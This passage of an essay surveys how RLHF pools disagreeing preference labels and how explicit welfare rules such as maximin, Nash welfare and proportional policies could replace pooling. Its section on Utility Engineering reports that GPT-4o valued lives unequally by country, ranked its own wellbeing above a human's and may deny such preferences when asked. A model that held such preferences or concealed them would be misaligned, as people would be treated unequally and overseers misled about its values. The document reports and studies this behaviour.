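The result changes if people mistakenly choose the answer they value less more often when they care less about the choice. Suppose each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities, picking A with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 1, majority users pick A only 52% of the time, because they value the answers almost equally, while minority users pick it 27% of the time. A then wins about 42% of comparisons overall, and the reward is 0.31 higher for B than for A.

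Strength of preference affects the labels only through this noise. As β rises, each group's choices become more predictable, and once β exceeds about 16, the reward favours A again. So a company that trained its labellers to be more consistent could end up with a model that serves users worse on average.

### The link to Borda counting

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Their result assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Borda count amounts to scoring by rank, which fails Arrow's independence condition.

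If Ana, Ben and Cleo labelled every pair of budget options without mistakes, P would come first, winning 78% of its comparisons. The reward scores would stay the same if Q became (2, 40, 280), the version that takes four fifths of Ana's income, because no household would change any labels.

The ranking of two answers also depends on which others are in the pool, so whoever chooses the pool influences which answer wins. Suppose the 60/40 case also includes an answer C, worth 0 to the majority and 0.5 to the minority. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. Without slips, B beats A in 40% of labels and C in all of them, for an average of 70%, while A averages 60%. The reward now favours B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If C were instead slightly worse than A for everyone, but still better than B for the majority, A would average 80%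 and B 40%.

In the first of these pools, the reward happens to pick the answer with the highest mean. But if the minority valued B at only 0.1 and C at 0.05, A would have the higher mean, 0.60 to 0.58, and every label would stay the same. Because the data are identical in the two cases, no method of analysing them could be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic procedure always recovers the order of mean utilities.

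They also show that the Borda count is a kind of average. It replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile in her own ranking of all the answers, then averages the percentiles across people. This is an interpersonal comparison, because it treats a rise of ten percentiles as worth the same to everyone. It resembles rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and likewise shrinks unusually large stakes.

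In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help with college applications and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If most users come from rich families, most labels will favour leaving it out. The majority gains slightly from shorter answers, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

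Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward orders answers correctly if people's utilities vary around the mean independently and in the same way for every answer, under a mild condition on that variation. This may be roughly true of matters such as tone, but it is false of the Pell Grant, where one group has far more at stake on one topic.

They tested the effects of pooling on labels that Anthropic had collected under two instructions. Half the labels marked the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on the pooled labels and one on each half, then used each model to score safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4%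 for the harmlessness model. On ordinary prompts, however, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer only about half the time, which is no better than chance, compared with 68% for the pooled model.

The proposed remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict. Each answer is then judged by the bottom of its range, which resembles maximin across labellers. In the better of two versions, this cut the 25% to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary prompts fell only to 66%. This is good evidence that pooling hides conflicts that a developer could find. However, the conflict was between two instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much pooling harms any group of people.

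### Rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

A reward model that can give any answer any score will never violate the Pareto principle by ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less. Real reward models are more constrained, because they must calculate scores from features of the text to judge unlabelled answers. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the case in which the reward and each labeller's utility are weighted sums of the same features. They proved that fitting the reward by minimising any of a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, sometimes violates the Pareto principle.

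A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose four answers have the following scores out of 100.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| K | 40 | 60 |
| L | 41 | 65 |
| M | 50 | 20 |
| N | 80 | 10 |

Two labellers care only about detail and a third cares only about warmth. Each labels all six pairs without error, and all three prefer L to K. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is roughly 0.0152 × detail − 0.0054 × warmth, which penalises warmth even though no labeller dislikes it, and scores K about 0.012 higher than L.

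This happens because M and N each beat K by two labels to one, although M has only 10 more points of detail than K and N has 40 more. To give M a large enough lead, the fit has to reward its other difference from K, its lack of warmth. The unanimous preference for L over K pushes the fit toward rewarding warmth, but K and L are so similar that getting this pair wrong adds little to the loss.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that violations remain possible if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. For each of these classes, they construct a set of answers that produces a violation. They conjecture that violations also remain possible for deeper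 networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

They also find that the choice of data can partly solve the problem. Each comparison has a direction in the space of features (more detail and less warmth, for instance) and a length, which is how far apart the two answers are. If the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between answers that nobody has labelled. Uniform directions aren't enough if the lengths vary. In the example, rescaling all six comparisons to the same length makes both weights positive and puts L ahead of K, but rescaling isn't guaranteed to work without uniform directions.

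Even ideal data do not guarantee majority consistency, which requires the reward to rank every pair of responses as the majority does whenever the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a reward is worse without it. If one group cares about detail and another about warmth, a majority-consistent reward would switch from one priority to the other as the first group's share passed 50%, but a developer might prefer to blend them.

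These proofs show that violations can occur, but not how often they occur in deployed reward models. Because large groups of labellers rarely agree unanimously, Hollender and Kraiczy think the results matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A reward that ranks a less helpful and more harmful answer above another is clearly defective, however its developers weigh the two principles.

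### The shortfall in average utility

A reward can respect every unanimous preference and still leave most people badly off. Gölz and colleagues measure the shortfall by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest mean utility any policy could achieve to the mean utility the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the mean utility that was possible.

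They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that users choose by the Bradley-Terry model with a common β, and that the number of labels is unlimited. If each user labels only one pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

If nothing penalizes or limits drift from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number. The table gives both for three values of β.

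| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25 |

An example with β set at 5 shows where the unavoidable part comes from. Suppose that 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Minority users nearly always pick A, but majority users pick against it only 62% of the time because their preference is so weak. A therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and the other answers tie with one another. The labels barely distinguish A from the other answers, although A's mean utility is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08.

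Asking each user for several labels could reveal a group that always picks A. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that, like most respectable voting rules, gives little weight to an answer that narrowly loses to every other answer.

RLHF can do far worse when it has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (about 2.5 times in 10,000, against 2.2 for a) because its few supporters always pick it. If nearly all the labels compare a or b with c, the reward therefore ranks b above a. This is harmless if the trained model can write c. But if the original model almost never writes c and the trained model has to stay close to it,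 training will push it towards b, whose mean utility is 0.0002, instead of a, whose mean utility is 0.1, giving a distortion of 500.

This case arises only when most of the labels involve an answer the model rarely writes. Developers can avoid this mismatch by having people compare answers drawn from the model itself, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF then performs. Nash learning from human feedback, a different training method, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the mismatch.

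The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model could give users a much lower mean utility than a lower-ranked one.

Distortion is a worst-case ratio, so it does not measure typical losses. It also depends on which level of utility counts as zero. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the β = 5 example would change 0.20 against 0.08 into 0.70 against 0.58, a much smaller ratio, without affecting anyone's choices. Using distortion also assumes that mean utility is the right target, so a method with a distortion of 1 could still leave a small group with nothing.

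### The sign estimator

The lower bound on distortion holds for arbitrary disagreements. Aouad and colleagues look for a condition under which labels do reveal the order of mean utilities. They first show that when the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution, the standard fit recovers a weighted average of users' utility functions. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across comparisons, where p is her probability of picking the first answer, so the fit favours users who are less certain of their choices. A comparison on which she is undecided contributes 0.25, and one on which she is 99% sure contributes about 0.01.

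They conclude that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people who care most. This seems too strong. As a user's utilities grow, her weight shrinks in the same proportion, so her influence levels off instead of vanishing. She ends up with something like a single vote, however much she has at stake. In their own example, 70% of users prefer option 1 by one unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. Option 1 wins at least 51% of comparisons whether M is 10 or 10,000.

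The sign estimator changes only the loss. The standard loss compares the predicted and actual frequency of each choice, so the margin of every preference matters. The sign estimator instead chooses the reward whose ranking agrees with the most labels, regardless of how much higher it scores the preferred answer. This recovers the order of mean utilities if people's deviations from the mean are symmetric, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Under that condition, the answer with the higher mean utility wins more than half the labels in every pair.

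A symmetric population has no minority with unusually high stakes, so symmetry excludes the cases that make pooling look unfair. With only two answers, the sign estimator and the standard fit both follow the majority of labels. Both therefore choose option 1 in the example above, and both choose A in the 60/40 case if nobody makes a mistake. The sign estimator corrects errors that come from fitting one reward model to many comparisons, but it doesn't supply the missing information about the intensity of people's preferences.

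Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a utility function to each persona and treated the average of these functions as the true average. The angle between the estimated and true averages (0° would be perfect) was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from 12 or 13% to about 8%. Another method, which tracks individual users and sorts them into groups, did better than the standard fit but worse than the sign estimator.

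The gain is substantial for such a small change, especially since the personas violated the symmetry assumption. But a single language model played all 200 people, and they differed only modestly, so real populations may disagree more or in other ways. The standard fit also agreed with the average on about seven in eight pairs, which suggests that pooling works reasonably well for everyday questions about helpfulness.

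### Whether pooled feedback is a fair compromise

Someone could accept most of these results and still defend RLHF as fair. Every label counts the same, and nobody gains influence by claiming to feel strongly. Borda counting is an established voting rule, and it often selects broadly acceptable options, such as P in the budget example. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. For example, most people would not want a chatbot to insult a few fanatics' enemies just because the fanatics would be ecstatic to see it.

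This defence works best when the stakes are similar for everyone. If A and B differ only in style, following the 60% who prefer A is reasonable. But if B mentions a drug interaction that endangers two users in five, and the others need only a few seconds to read about it, very few people would call A a fair compromise, even among those who voted for it.

But counting labels equally, like averaging over requests, doesn't give people equal weight. Someone who labels a thousand pairs has a thousand times the influence of someone who labels one, and users who label nothing have none. The fitted reward also doesn't necessarily lead to a compromise between groups, since training with a light penalty turned a 60/40 division into 98% for one side.

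Labellers can also manipulate Borda counting. In the first version of the three-answer example, B wins with 70% against 60% for A. If the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. One labeller among thousands has little reason to lie, but an organised campaign could manipulate a system that learns from public feedback in this way.

### What social choice theory can contribute

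In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use the theory of voting and collective decisions to help design the aggregation. The theory has already helped with diagnosis by supplying the Borda result, the Pareto test and the idea of distortion. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), it also reveals a wider range of explicit ways to handle disagreement. Ge and colleagues, for example, adapted a voting rule to satisfy both the Pareto principle and majority consistency for linear rewards.

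But much of the classical theory fits language models poorly. It usually assumes a short, fixed list of candidates that voters can rank. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, using a limited class of functions. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that the real alternatives are different settings of a model's enormous number of parameters, which no voter could rank. Some of the theory's recommendations are also unattractive. Under the traditional assumption that voters make no mistakes, the deterministic rule with the lowest distortion is plurality, which counts only first choices, while Borda's distortion is infinite. Gölz and colleagues regard this as a defect of the traditional framework, and their bounds for Borda are finite because they assume noisy choices.

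The theory also can't determine which goal to choose. In the 60/40 case with error-free labels, majority consistency requires A, while mean utility favours B. A developer who prefers the majority criterion can keep using comparisons, but one who prefers mean utility has to collect other data, because it can't be determined from those labels.

An alternative is to ask people for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward to people's actual utilities by least squares recovers the mean. But people can exaggerate their ratings. If the majority in the 60/40 case rated B at 0 instead of 0.9, B's mean would fall from 0.94 to 0.40, and A would win with 0.60.

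## AI systems trained or tested on explicit welfare criteria

Pooling preference labels combines people's preferences by a rule that nobody chose. A developer can instead estimate what each group wants and combine the estimates by a stated rule, such as maximin. This makes the value judgment explicit, but it takes more data and computing, and the developer has to address the interpersonal comparisons of welfare that are implicit in pooling.

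### Maximin between groups of users

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to better serve whichever group of users it currently serves worst. The method doesn't require knowing in advance who belongs to which group.

1. The system starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that makes her labels most probable. It then refits each reward model to its own users' labels and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
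2. At each step of reinforcement learning, the system calculates every group's average reward from the language model's current answers, then updates the language model to raise the lowest one.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two groups' preferences were largely compatible, so one model could suit both, but training on the pooled reward did not produce it.

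A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating 60 users from two groups with different tastes. After four rounds, the sorting stage had assigned every user to the correct group. The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's. Each cell gives the percentage for the first group, then for the second. In the last column, the second group is the minority.

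| Pair of groups | Maximin | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

When the first group had ten times as many users as the second, pooling left the second group worse off than it would have been without the training. Maximin hardly hurt the first group, whose best pooled result across all the mixtures that Chakraborty and colleagues tried was only about one point above its result under maximin.

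The last column exaggerates the benefit, however. Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting users only from two groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the middle column, where maximin's lead is 1 to 2 points for the first group and 2 to 8 for the second. The test also had only 50 prompts, so a single answer could move a result by two points. The experiment supports the claim that maximin can help a minority with little loss to others, but it doesn't show how large that loss is when one group can gain only if another loses, as when Ana gains and Cleo loses under R.

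The method also protects groups rather than individuals, and the developer chooses how many groups there are. Suppose the sorting stage grouped Ana with Cleo and left Ben alone. Ana and Cleo's average income is at least 83 under every option, so Ben would always be the worst-off group. Maximin would choose P, the only policy that helps him, and would rank Q and R equally, although Ana's income is 8 under one and 18 under the other.

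*MPO* (2025) raises two further practical objections: fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. It proposes a way to combine preferences that uses less compute.

### Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian training

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, leave the choice of welfare rule open. They assume that every label records which party, a person or a stakeholder group, gave it. The system learns a reward for each party, then looks for the single policy that maximizes the average (utilitarian), product (Nash) or minimum (egalitarian) of the parties' rewards.

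An example with three answers illustrates the need to record which group gave each preference label. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair of answers splits the pooled labels evenly, so a pooled reward cannot identify B as the compromise. If the system knows each half's rewards, the Nash and egalitarian rules both choose B, but the utilitarian rule still doesn't, because all three answers have the same average value. Recording who gave each label helps here only if the developer also cares about distribution.

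A limited set of labels leaves each party's reward uncertain, so the system judges a policy by the lowest welfare score consistent with the data. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

C × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of labels per party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and r is the much smaller number of underlying dimensions on which the parties' tastes differ. C is larger when the labels provide little information about the answers the best policy would give, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling n halves the bound. Adding parties shrinks the middle term, because every party's labels help to estimate the shared dimensions. The same bound holds for all three rules, so it gives no statistical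 reason to prefer one.

The guarantee requires that the parties are known and fixed, label honestly, and have rewards that are linear in the features. Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that parties can gain by lying under methods of this kind, including theirs. They also cover cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent. For these, the system searches for a randomised policy that no rival policy beats by more than a small margin, averaged over the parties.

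The Nash version was tested in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. It came closer to the best achievable Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling the labels. More data helped the separate fits, but the pooled ones remained substantially below the best achievable Nash welfare, even when every party had equal weight in the pool. The Nash policy also beat a pooled policy on average and minimum welfare. Because switching from the pooled policy to the Nash policy improved all three measures, the simulation doesn't show how much average welfare would be lost by maximizing Nash welfare instead of the average.

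A more basic difficulty is that the zero point of each party's scale can change the result but, as with distortion, the information needed is missing from the labels. Suppose answer X is worth 5 to one party and 0.5 to another, while Y is worth 2 to each. Y has the higher product, 4 against 2.5. If the developer adds 10 to every reward, X has the higher product, 157.5 against 144.

Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant large enough to make every reward positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant may favour a different policy. The larger the constant, the more the Nash rule behaves like a plain sum. Adding the same constant to every party's rewards doesn't change which policy maximin selects, but adding different constants can. The labels don't establish that a reward of 3 means the same for two separately fitted groups. MaxMin-RLHF therefore compares reward levels without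 data to support the comparison, so an arbitrary scale can decide who counts as worst off even though the rule is explicit.

### Answering in proportion to support

Another approach uses no rewards and gives each group's favourite answer a share of the output. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require such a policy to have four properties.

- **Monotonicity.** An answer's probability never falls because somebody ranks it higher.
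- **Pareto efficiency.** The policy favours an answer that everyone prefers to another.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** If a share w of people like an answer best, its probability is at least αw. At α = 1 the policy is exactly proportional.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** By misreporting its preferences, a group can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

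If people name their favourite answers, it is easy to make each answer's probability exactly proportional to the share of people who like it best. Those shares can't be determined from pairwise labels, so Kim and colleagues calculate upper limits on them. If 60% of people prefer a particular rival to an answer, at most 40% can like that answer best. Kim and colleagues then give each answer a probability proportional to u, the lowest of its limits across all rivals.

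In the three-answer case from the discussion of Borda counting, 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the sizes of the two groups. The policy does less well in Zhong and colleagues' example, where every limit is one half. Each answer then appears a third of the time, including B, which is nobody's favourite. Each half of the population has an expected reward of 0.5, the same as if the policy always gave B, but gets its worst answer a third of the time.

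Kim and colleagues prove that the method has all four properties, though the guarantees can be weak. No method that uses only pairwise labels can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of answers. In the worst case, the limit on the probability that a group can secure for its favourite by manipulation is (1 + w)/2, where w is the group's share of the population. This would allow a group of 10% to reach 55%. The limit is 50% if the group is no more than half the population and no more than half of all people prefer its favourite to the strongest rival.

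In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy had much lower average performance than standard RLHF. The film chosen by RLHF beat a randomly picked film in 77.8% of comparisons, but α was 0 because some groups' favourites never appeared. The proportional policy raised α to 0.49 but won only 59.9% of comparisons. Random choice would win half the time, so the proportional policy lost nearly two thirds of RLHF's improvement over chance. Increasing a parameter β gradually moves the policy towards the options with the highest limits, and at large values the policy matches RLHF on both measures. Manipulation gained a group 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with β = 1.

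They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On an artificial task about favourite colours, the proportional version won 61.6% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 85.7% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that skips the separate reward model. The proportional version's α was still only 0.09. On more realistic prompts, its win rate was less than one percentage point below DPO's. On these prompts, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when users differed over style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed over level of expertise.

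Proportionality suits film recommendations because a viewer who dislikes tonight's suggestion can wait for tomorrow's. It is a poor rule when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. In the drug interaction case, a proportional model would leave out the warning 60% of the time.

### Counting the model's own "welfare"

In *GTAlign* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues train a language model on a form of Nash welfare that, unusually, counts the model itself as a party alongside the user. The reward is √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Before answering, the model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user under several kinds of response, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question, and picks the kind with the highest joint score.

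The method balances two weighted lists of engineering goals, U and L, although its name suggests a bargain between two beings with interests. U gives a weight of 0.5 to the quality of the answer, 0.3 to short reasoning and 0.2 to a suitable length. L gives 0.4 to the same quality score, 0.2 to length, 0.2 to following the required format and 0.2 to the quality of the payoff table. Both lists include a concern for the user, and nothing in L measures how the model fares.

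The table compares the finished model with one trained on U alone.

| Test | User welfare: U alone | User welfare: product | Answer quality: U alone | Answer quality: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.378 | 0.417 | 0.455 | 0.498 |
| Writing | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.662 | 0.762 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.735 | 0.656 | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| Safety | 0.751 | 0.622 | 0.725 | 0.980 |

Training with the product reward improved answer quality on every test but lowered user welfare, U, on three of the four, because U also penalises length and delay. Zhu and colleagues report that the product reward achieved the highest social welfare, but they measured social welfare with the same formula they used for training. In a small user study, three people rated the finished model 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a model trained to imitate good answers. The study didn't include the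 model trained on U alone, so it doesn't show whether users gain from the second term.

The term L could also stand for the company that sells the model. Zhu and colleagues show that a provider can edit the payoff table while the model is answering to suit its pricing, and they acknowledge the risk of manipulation. A provider that charges a flat subscription saves money on short answers, while one that charges by the word earns more from long ones. If L stood for the provider's profit, multiplying the two terms would give the company's commercial interest the same weight as the user's interest.

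### Taxes, games and consensus statements

In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce presented in 2020, simulated workers learn to gather materials, trade and build houses, while a second learning system sets their income tax. The tax-setting system's objective is equality multiplied by productivity, which is measured as total income. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, after the coefficient is rescaled to equal 1 when one worker has everything.

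For three people, that product simplifies to twice the lowest income plus the middle one. R scores 76, P 64, S 60 and Q 56. Cleo's income cancels out, so S would still score 60 if her income fell from 160 to 41. The richest person's income has no weight in a population of any size, so equality times productivity fails the strong Pareto criterion. With simulated taxpayers, the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over baselines that included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With people recruited online instead, the learned taxes achieved a trade-off similar to that of Saez's formula.

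In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to share out a common fund in a way that would win players' votes. Players started with unequal endowments and chose how much to contribute to the fund, which grew before the system or a rival rule divided it. The system learned a rule that partly made up for unequal starting points and gave little back to players who had contributed a small fraction of what they had. Majorities preferred this rule to the ones people had designed. The votes give the system a kind of democratic mandate that a formula lacks, but a majority vote, like error-free preference labels, doesn't record how much the losing side minds.

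Also in 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model to write statements that a group of people with different political opinions could endorse. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions to choose one. They tried several isoelastic welfare functions. People preferred the chosen statements to the best opinions written by members of the group more than 65% of the time. Zhong and colleagues see the same pattern in Bakker's results as in their own simulation, where training for one welfare criterion also improved the others. This is plausible for consensus statements, since a draft that angers nobody tends to have both a high average rating and a high minimum, but there are fewer chances to raise both when dividing a fixed budget.

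A successor, the Habermas Machine (2024), replaced the welfare function with a voting procedure that combines the members' predicted rankings of the drafts. This avoids comparing one member's approval with another's, but it discards information about how strongly each member prefers one draft to another.

### How language models divide work

People can already ask language models to allocate things, though most models have no stated welfare rule. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 models allocate. In each run, a model assigns 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. The number of questions each recipient gets stands for its welfare, as jobs might for a person. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the questions assigned, and the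 overall score is the product of the two.

The table compares three of the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of the most efficient so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

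(The scores aren't exact products of the two columns, presumably because Shi and colleagues multiplied the values for each run and then averaged over 63 runs.) DeepSeek-V3 ranked first among the models and GPT-5-High last, almost the reverse of their positions on Chatbot Arena.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, but their own baselines make this doubtful. A utilitarian who cared only about output would have done roughly what the last rule did, and no model reached 60% of that rule's efficiency. Every model divided the work less equally than random choice did. Giving each question to whoever had received the fewest was far more equal than GPT-5-High's allocation and nearly as efficient. Two of the simple rules outscored every model, and random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models.

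The models' choices look more like poor judgment than a preference for efficiency. Shi and colleagues found that low-scoring models relied more on the initial ability ratings than on how the recipients performed. The models could also see only their last three turns, while the simple rules used running totals, which may explain part of the gap.

The allocations changed easily. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its equality from 0.59 to 0.45. Shi and colleagues also added four kinds of persuasion to the instructions for ten of the models. Promising rewards for equal distributions and threatening penalties for unequal ones each raised equality by an average of 0.08, but lowered efficiency by 7.3 and 6.3 points respectively. Evidence about social norms raised equality by 0.03, and presenting fairness as an intrinsic value raised it by 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most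 strongly, with threats raising its equality by 0.23 and lowering its efficiency by 17.9 points. A government that used such a model as a budget adviser would therefore set the model's degree of inequality aversion whenever it edited the prompt, probably without knowing what degree it had chosen.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a welfare function in models' stated preferences. They had each model choose between two states of the world by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias toward the first, and fitted a utility to every outcome. Across 23 models and 500 outcomes, larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences.

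To compare lives, they described outcomes as N units of a good X, such as lives in a given country, and fitted the curve

U = a ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each good. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and those above American lives, and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

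A system that allocated medicine by those rates would violate the most basic requirement of a fair measure, that swapping two people's positions changes nothing. But either a strong or a weak bias can produce a ratio of ten to one. Suppose the curves for the two countries have the same a and the same amount of noise. A rate of ten then means that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life as often as it picks ten American lives over one American life. If that happens 99% of the time, the bias is overwhelming. But if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, so that it picks ten over one only 60% of the time, a 60% lean towards Japan is enough to produce the same rate. The forced choice also means that the model can only indicate that the lives are equally valuable by answering inconsistently.

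The curve also implies that saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000, so GPT-4o's answers didn't fit a plain sum of lives even within one country.

It is also unclear how well such answers predict what a model would do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities guide choices, but choosing a painting in a hypothetical fire is very different from running a hospital budget. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on profiles from US census data, and report that this reduced the model's political bias.

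### Agents with different welfare functions

AI systems that each follow a defensible rule consistently can still do harm together if their rules differ. Suppose two governments must agree on one of the four budgets, and S stays in force if they don't. One government's AI adviser ranks budgets by the sum of household incomes and insists on Q, while the other's ranks them by the sum of the logarithms of those incomes and insists on R. The governments therefore fail to agree and S stays in force, although P ranks above S by both measures.

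*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Julian Stastny and colleagues, reports experiments in which learning agents failed to cooperate because they had learned to do so under different welfare functions. Each agent could treat the other's idea of a fair outcome as a refusal to cooperate. The experiments used games with several cooperative outcomes, while earlier research had mostly used games with one obvious one.

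Stastny's team then built agents that could act on more than one welfare function, and these cooperated significantly more often. However, a partner can push an agent that accepts several standards of fairness towards whichever one suits the partner. If the first adviser accepts either formula, the governments will reach an agreement, but the second adviser has no reason to settle for P when it can insist on R.

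## Maximising the total under limits on individual loss

A sum of incomes or utilities can rank a severe loss to Ana as an improvement if enough other people gain, and so can every inequality-averse formula short of maximin. A designer who wants to rule this out without adopting maximin can keep the total as the objective and add welfare floors, which are levels below which no person's welfare may fall. The adviser then maximises

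w₁ + … + wₙ, subject to wᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every person i,

where bᵢ is person i's floor. The table applies a single floor to all three households, in thousands of dollars.

| Floor | Options that meet it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | S, P, Q, R | Q |
| above 8, up to 10 | S, P, R | P |
| above 10, up to 11 | P, R | P |
| above 11, up to 18 | R | R |
| above 18 | none | none |

A floor of 10 rules out Q and selects P, which has the highest total of the remaining options. A floor of 15 leaves only R, although R has the lowest total of all. A $1 increase in the floor, from $11,000 to $11,001, is enough to change the choice and lower the country's income by $12,000 a year. Distribution above the floor makes no difference. With a floor of 10, the adviser would drop P for a policy that left Ana on 10 and Ben on 40 and raised Cleo to 169.

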